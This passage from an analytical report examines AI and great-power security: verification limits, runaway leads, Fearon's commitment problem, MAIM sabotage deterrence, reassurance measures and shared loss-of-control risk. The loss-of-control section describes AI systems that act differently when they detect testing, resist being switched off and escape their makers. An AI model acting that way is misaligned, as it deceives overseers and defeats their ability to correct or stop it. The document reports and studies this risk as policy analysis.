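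It doesn't solve the problem of algorithms either. Two years after the treaty in the table, a cheat would need only about 800 old chips without the special processor. Old chips wear out, but the number needed falls faster. The parties could tighten the rules on the newer chips as algorithms improved. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring consensus for such changes to prevent abuse. Consensus would protect each state from rules imposed by its rival, but it would also let a state that preferred an outdated limit block a stricter one.

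Governments would have to decide how much doubt to accept, whatever the technology. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that neither number came from a seismologist. Opponents of a ban correctly pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion in a huge underground cavern, though this would have been hard to do without leaving other evidence. That year's treaty did not cover underground tests, and the superpowers continued them for decades. An AI agreement limited to what each side can check from outside would leave a similar gap for small training runs, and better algorithms would widen it every year.

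## Decisive advantage and loss of control

A small secret training run would matter little if it put the cheating state only a few months ahead of its rivals. Most theories of alliances and security regimes assume leads of this kind, which other states notice and have time to respond to. But a lead in AI could grow by itself, since AI can do AI research, and the technology could also endanger the people who built it.

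### When a lead grows by itself

Suppose one country is six months ahead of another in AI, and both advance at the same speed until each builds AI that makes its research four times faster. In the six months before its rival reaches that point, the leader makes progress that would previously have taken two years, so its lead in capability quadruples. The rival is still six months behind in time, because it can follow the same path. The wider gap is therefore dangerous mainly if six months is long enough for the leader to turn better AI into power over other states, or to stop the rival from following.

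Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers about what would happen once AI outperformed people at most tasks. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years.

Balancing takes much longer than six months. France and Russia allied against Germany in 1894, but Britain did not settle its differences with both of them until 1907. Weaker states would also gain little by pooling inferior models. A state that expects a rival's lead to grow quickly therefore has less reason to look for allies and more reason to stop the rival early.

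### Why a rising power can't simply promise restraint

The leader could try to prevent this by promising not to abuse its future strength. James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why such promises can fail even when both sides would lose by fighting.

Suppose two states contest something worth 1 a year for ten years, and a war would give the winner all of it. The weakening state has a 50 percent chance of winning now and would lose 1 by fighting, so war is worth 4 to it (half of 10, minus 1). If it waits, the most its rival can give it this year is the year's whole benefit, worth 1. After that, the rival has no reason to give it more than it could get by fighting from its weaker position.

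| Its chance of winning from next year | The most it can expect from waiting | Does it fight now? |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 4.05 | No |
| 40% | 3.6 | Yes |
| 0% | 1 | Yes |

War would also hurt the rival, so today it would willingly promise the other state a larger share of the benefits in later years. But nobody could hold it to that promise once it was stronger. Fearon called this a commitment problem. It can arise even if neither state misjudges the other or wants war for its own sake.

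The speed of the shift is crucial. In the example, concessions by the rising state can make up for a fall from 50 to 45 percent, but not for a fall to 40. An AI lead that took twenty years to develop would leave far more room for bargaining than one that took a year.

The last row represents a decisive advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose terms on every rival. The weakening state would then fight unless the damage it suffered from war exceeded 4, or 40 percent of everything at stake. A nuclear war would surely do more damage than that. The commitment problem therefore leads to a preventive attack between nuclear powers only if the attacker expects to keep the fighting limited or thinks submission would be about as bad as nuclear war.

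### Whether a decisive advantage is possible

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, Karl Mueller of RAND lists what enthusiasts expect artificial general intelligence to give its owner: unstoppable attacks, impenetrable defences, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's politics. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues worry that AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would leave the rival without a nuclear deterrent.

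In a chapter in the same collection, Fearon says he thinks nuclear deterrence would survive. Nuclear weapons let even a weak state threaten an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, which states usually had to do in the past. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome can win even if it is weaker.

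To change this, AI would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed a rival's whole arsenal or a nearly perfect defence. If the rival has 200 weapons and an attack on any one of them succeeds 99 percent of the time, the chance of destroying them all is only 13 percent. At 99.9 percent it rises to 82 percent, but a leader would be risking cities on an estimate that no one could test. The rival could also add decoys, choose its plans at random, or smuggle bombs into the attacker's country. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal.

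The calculation assumes that each attack succeeds or fails independently, so it does not apply to a single cyber attack that paralyses the rival's whole command system. This is probably the best reason to think that AI could succeed where missiles would not. Fearon replies that states can isolate their command systems from outside networks. Paralysis would also be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the rival's weapons or overthrow its government before the system recovered.

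Rendall and colleagues are less confident than Fearon. They compare people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. That is a good reason to be unsure of Fearon's conclusion, but it isn't evidence that a disarming strike is likely. Even superintelligence would need factories, sensors and missiles, and Fearon points out that many people and organisations have to change what they do before a brilliant design becomes a working weapon.

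Fearon's argument applies only to countries that have nuclear weapons or an ally willing to use them. A state that could not coerce China might still impose terms on Brazil. His conclusion also concerns what AI could do, but governments act on what they fear it could do. Mueller stresses that a leader who wrongly believed the country's deterrent was about to fail would have much the same reason to attack as one who was right.

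### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, as a way to keep the peace without trusting the leader's promises. A state would not try to dominate through AI because it would expect its rivals to disable the project. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* describes possible attacks ranging from hacking data centres to physical strikes on chips and power supplies.

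*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in TIME, argues that a country on the verge of superintelligence would be a national emergency for its rivals, who might threaten sabotage "rather than cede power". It argues that states are already approaching this condition, known as MAIM, and could make it more stable by, for example, telling each other which provocations would lead to which attacks and building their data centres far from cities.

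Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is named after mutual assured destruction, under which a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state instead threatens to attack first, to stop an AI project that its rival is running at home. It therefore has to recognise when the project becomes dangerous, succeed in stopping it, and avoid a wider war.

Recognising when a developer has crossed the line may be the hardest part. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja focus on "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors with broad freedom and little human oversight. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals would find it harder to observe each other's progress than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. This objection has since become stronger, because AI has taken over research gradually and there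 may be no particular day on which a developer crosses the line. Satellite pictures can't show whether the models in a data centre are answering customers or designing their successors. A spy might find out, but the spy's government would have trouble proving it to anyone else.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, notes that any such plan also assumes that stopping a project at some observable level would prevent smarter-than-human AI. Better algorithms make this assumption less likely to hold over time. If efficiency rises sixfold a year and a destroyed data centre takes a year to replace, the builder will need only a sixth as many chips to repeat the work. Stolen or hidden copies of a model would also survive. If a developer keeps copies at 20 sites and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each, the attacker has only a 12 percent chance of destroying them all.

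Fearon's argument about first strikes applies here too, but with the advantage on the other side. Nuclear deterrence can work if a few weapons survive, because a few are enough to destroy cities. Sabotage can fail if one copy of a model survives. Supporters of sabotage could fairly reply that a delay may be enough if the two governments use it to negotiate. But attacks can harden a government's resolve. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein started a larger, secret nuclear programme.

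The risk of escalation depends on the kind of attack. Mueller expects nuclear and conventional forces to deter large strikes on American or Chinese infrastructure, but neither side would respond to a small enough attack with nuclear weapons, and nobody knows exactly where that threshold is. Small cyber attacks are also hard to trace, so a state that thought it could hide its role would not worry much about retaliation. Governments that wanted to protect their data centres might even put them near civilians to make an attack seem more likely to escalate, although *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, recommends the opposite.

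Retaliating in kind may not work either. Mueller notes that a state losing the race might gladly trade "its rook for an opponent's queen", and connects this to the critique of MAIM in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). If both sides lose their best data centres, the one that was ahead loses more. This makes the laggard's threat more credible, as MAIM requires, but also gives the laggard a reason to attack before the leader has crossed any red line.

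Other critics doubt that governments would act at all. Abecassis suggests that states may lack the foresight to consider drastic measures against a racing rival, as does *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney. Chinese leaders might also prefer to let American companies do the expensive work and then copy it, in which case sabotage would only hurt China. Hendrycks and Khoja answer in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that security services will understand the stakes. They add that even a state's allies would fear an intelligence recursion, since they too would suffer if the state lost control of it.

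That reply may be right about whether governments would want to intervene, but a project they want to stop may still be hard to find or destroy. The threat of sabotage might make a government hesitate before announcing an enormous project at a single site, but it looks much less reliable against the dispersed commercial research that the United States has.

Mueller's RAND colleague Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurances and greater resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want the United States to concentrate on withstanding shocks rather than winning the race. A state can build much of this resilience without alarming anyone. But the better a state protects its AI projects, the less its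 rivals can rely on sabotage to stop them, so a government can't fully pursue both resilience and sabotage.

### How a leading state could reassure its rivals

Assurances bring back the commitment problem. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't threaten their survival even if it could. They don't assume that AI would give it that power, since a rival's fear alone could cause a war.

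They identify two obstacles, the power shift problem and the type shift problem. The first is that a penalty that looks severe today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. The second is that a country's intentions can change, either because new leaders take office or because power changes the existing ones. For example, a Chinese official who completely trusted the current US president would still have to consider whether to trust the next one.

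Patell and Guest adapt Fearon's theory of costly signals to this situation. In their model, a rival cannot use a sunk cost to tell whether the leading state is restrained or aggressive. Suppose a war would cost the leading state 30, and an aggressive state would gain 100 by dominating its rival. A restrained state would accept a sunk cost of up to 30 to avert a preventive attack. An aggressive one would accept up to 130, because it would avoid the war and also keep its chance of dominance. The aggressive state would therefore accept any sunk cost that the restrained one would.

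A penalty that falls only on a state that breaks its word could work, but in this example it would have to be at least 100. Reputation is unlikely to be worth so much to a state that no longer needs anyone's cooperation. Patell and Guest therefore consider stronger measures as well:

| Measure | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk or continuing costs | Paying for research on making AI follow its rules | An aggressive state would pay them too |
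| Tying hands | A public pledge, backed by a larger role for Congress in decisions to use force | Voters may forgive a broken promise that benefits them |
| Reducible costs | AI chips held abroad, which the host would destroy if the United States attacked | A dominant state might seize them first |
| Foreclosure guarantees | Weapons that can fire only in response to an attack | Rivals must be sure there are no others, and that nobody can fool the sensors |

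The chips are an ingenious example because the United States could keep using them remotely, so it would not have to set a date for their return. But Patell and Guest consider all the strongest measures speculative and politically unlikely. A guarantee built into one AI system would also be of little use if that system could help design a successor without it.

Some of their other proposals are possible now. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. The Pentagon could stop limiting reports on its most secret programmes to a few members of Congress, at least for weapons derived from AI. Each measure would be weak alone, but Patell and Guest think several together might be enough.

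They are more optimistic when they allow for uncertainty. A rival considering an attack has to judge how likely it is that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, and that it would use the advantage to destroy the rival's independence. If the rival puts each of these at 50 percent, assuming the ones before it are true, it sees a 12.5 percent chance of disaster. If it would attack only when that chance was above 10 percent, lowering its estimate of American aggression from 50 to 35 percent would be enough to prevent a war.

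Reassurance becomes harder as the technology improves. If the rival's first two estimates rise to 90 percent, it will hold back only if it puts the chance of American aggression below about 12 percent. Governments therefore have the best chance of building confidence before a decisive advantage seems close, although that is when they feel the least need to do it.

American policy in 2026 moved mostly in the opposite direction. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, commanders seem unlikely to accept a model that refused to help attack another country's sovereignty. A promise of restraint would be more credible if Washington first showed that it could accept such limits.

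### Loss of control as a common threat

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence carries three risks. A country could lose the race, the race could cause a war, or people could lose control of the technology, whoever built it. The first two risks are familiar from older arms races, but the third is new.

Their explanation starts with training, which rewards an AI system for what it does, although developers often can't tell why it behaves that way. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training and very different behaviour afterwards. Current models can often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes act differently when they do. A system with almost any goal would also have a reason to prevent people from switching it off, and a superintelligent one might be able to. Fearon's case for nuclear deterrence doesn't apply to an AI that has escaped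 its makers, because such an AI has no cities that a state could threaten.

The logic of balancing implies that a danger to everyone should bring rivals together, as Germany did with the United States and the Soviet Union. But a common enemy doesn't always have this effect. China's Nationalists and Communists formed a united front against Japan in 1937, yet Nationalist troops attacked a Communist army in 1941. Each party wanted to be strong enough to fight the other once Japan had gone.

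Cooperation against a dangerous AI is harder still because the AI would come from one of the rivals' own laboratories, whereas Germany and Japan were outside the alliances against them. Every ally could help by fighting those countries, but each rival would help mainly by not building the AI. The rivals would therefore need a security regime rather than an alliance. Fear of a common danger gives them a reason to want one, but neither side can tell from that fear whether the other is keeping to it.

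Governments also have to agree that the danger is real, but experts are divided. In the 2023 survey, 40 percent of researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rendall and colleagues quote Rose Hadshar's conclusion, also from 2023, that it was hard to be extremely confident either that such AI posed a large existential risk or that it posed none. They think the possible harm justifies precautions even for people who consider it unlikely. That is reasonable for precautions that require little sacrifice, but a government that doubts the danger will be less willing to give up a technological lead.

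Disagreement also gives the least cautious actor too much influence, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five developers independently assess an unsafe system, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe to build. There is a 41 percent chance that at least one will go ahead.

### The hope of winning safely

Governments that agree superintelligence is dangerous might still race to build it, because each thinks the other would be less careful. For example, the American and Chinese governments might care only about avoiding loss of control. Each might think that it would run a 10 percent risk of this if it built superintelligence itself, and that its rival would run a 30 percent risk. If each also assumes that the first to succeed can stop the other, it will build whenever it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival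 would otherwise do so. If both see such a chance, both will race, each believing that it is protecting the world from the other.

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for an American lead on similar grounds in 2024, saying that the United States could use part of a large lead to make AI safe. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would not attack first and that an American government would choose to use the lead that way. They say the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be properly aligned. A careful leader could reasonably hope to win safely, but only with a long lead.

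Fear of the rival can also outweigh fear of the technology. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from MAIM's proponents that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they thought the alternative was falling behind. Similarly, some people said during the Cold War that they would rather die than live under communism.

Nathan Alexander Sears, a political scientist, tried to explain such choices in his 2023 doctoral thesis, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*. Macrosecuritization means treating something as a threat to the security of a group larger than one nation, in this case all of humanity. Sears argued that it depends on agreement among the great powers, which their rivalry makes hard to reach. Leaders will want more of a dangerous technology if they see it mainly as something an enemy might get first, and less if they see it as a danger to humanity.

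The American decision to build the hydrogen bomb fits his account well. In 1949 the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi told the government that such a weapon would be a danger to humanity as a whole. When President Truman met his advisers in January 1950 to decide, he asked whether the Russians could build one, which was a question about the threat to the United States rather than to humanity. His advisers said yes, and he approved the programme.

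Rivals can sometimes cooperate against a shared danger. In 1958 the Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign to eradicate smallpox, which succeeded with important later support from the United States. Neither country had to give up anything that mattered to its security, and both could see the harm the disease did. Yet Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, later said that his government had stockpiled smallpox as a weapon. Such a weapon became more dangerous as the disease disappeared and countries stopped vaccinating.

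The same AI systems create both the danger and the advantage, and much of the harm is still hypothetical. Even after the Hugging Face breach, the two governments agreed on a hotline but no limits. Leaders who blamed the breach on one company's faulty precautions could still believe their own developers would be more careful.

Rendall and colleagues therefore put much of their hope in safety research. No state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods for preventing this, even without a treaty. They compare this to the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which help prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

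Sharing research could also weaken the motive for racing in the example above. If each government believed that its rival's project carried a risk of only 12 percent and its own 10 percent, fear of loss of control would justify building first only if the rival was more than 83 percent likely to build. But some safety methods also make models more useful, so governments may not want to share them. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that apparent success could also make people complacent. A government convinced that superintelligence was safe would have no reason to fear its own project and might still want to finish it before anyone else.
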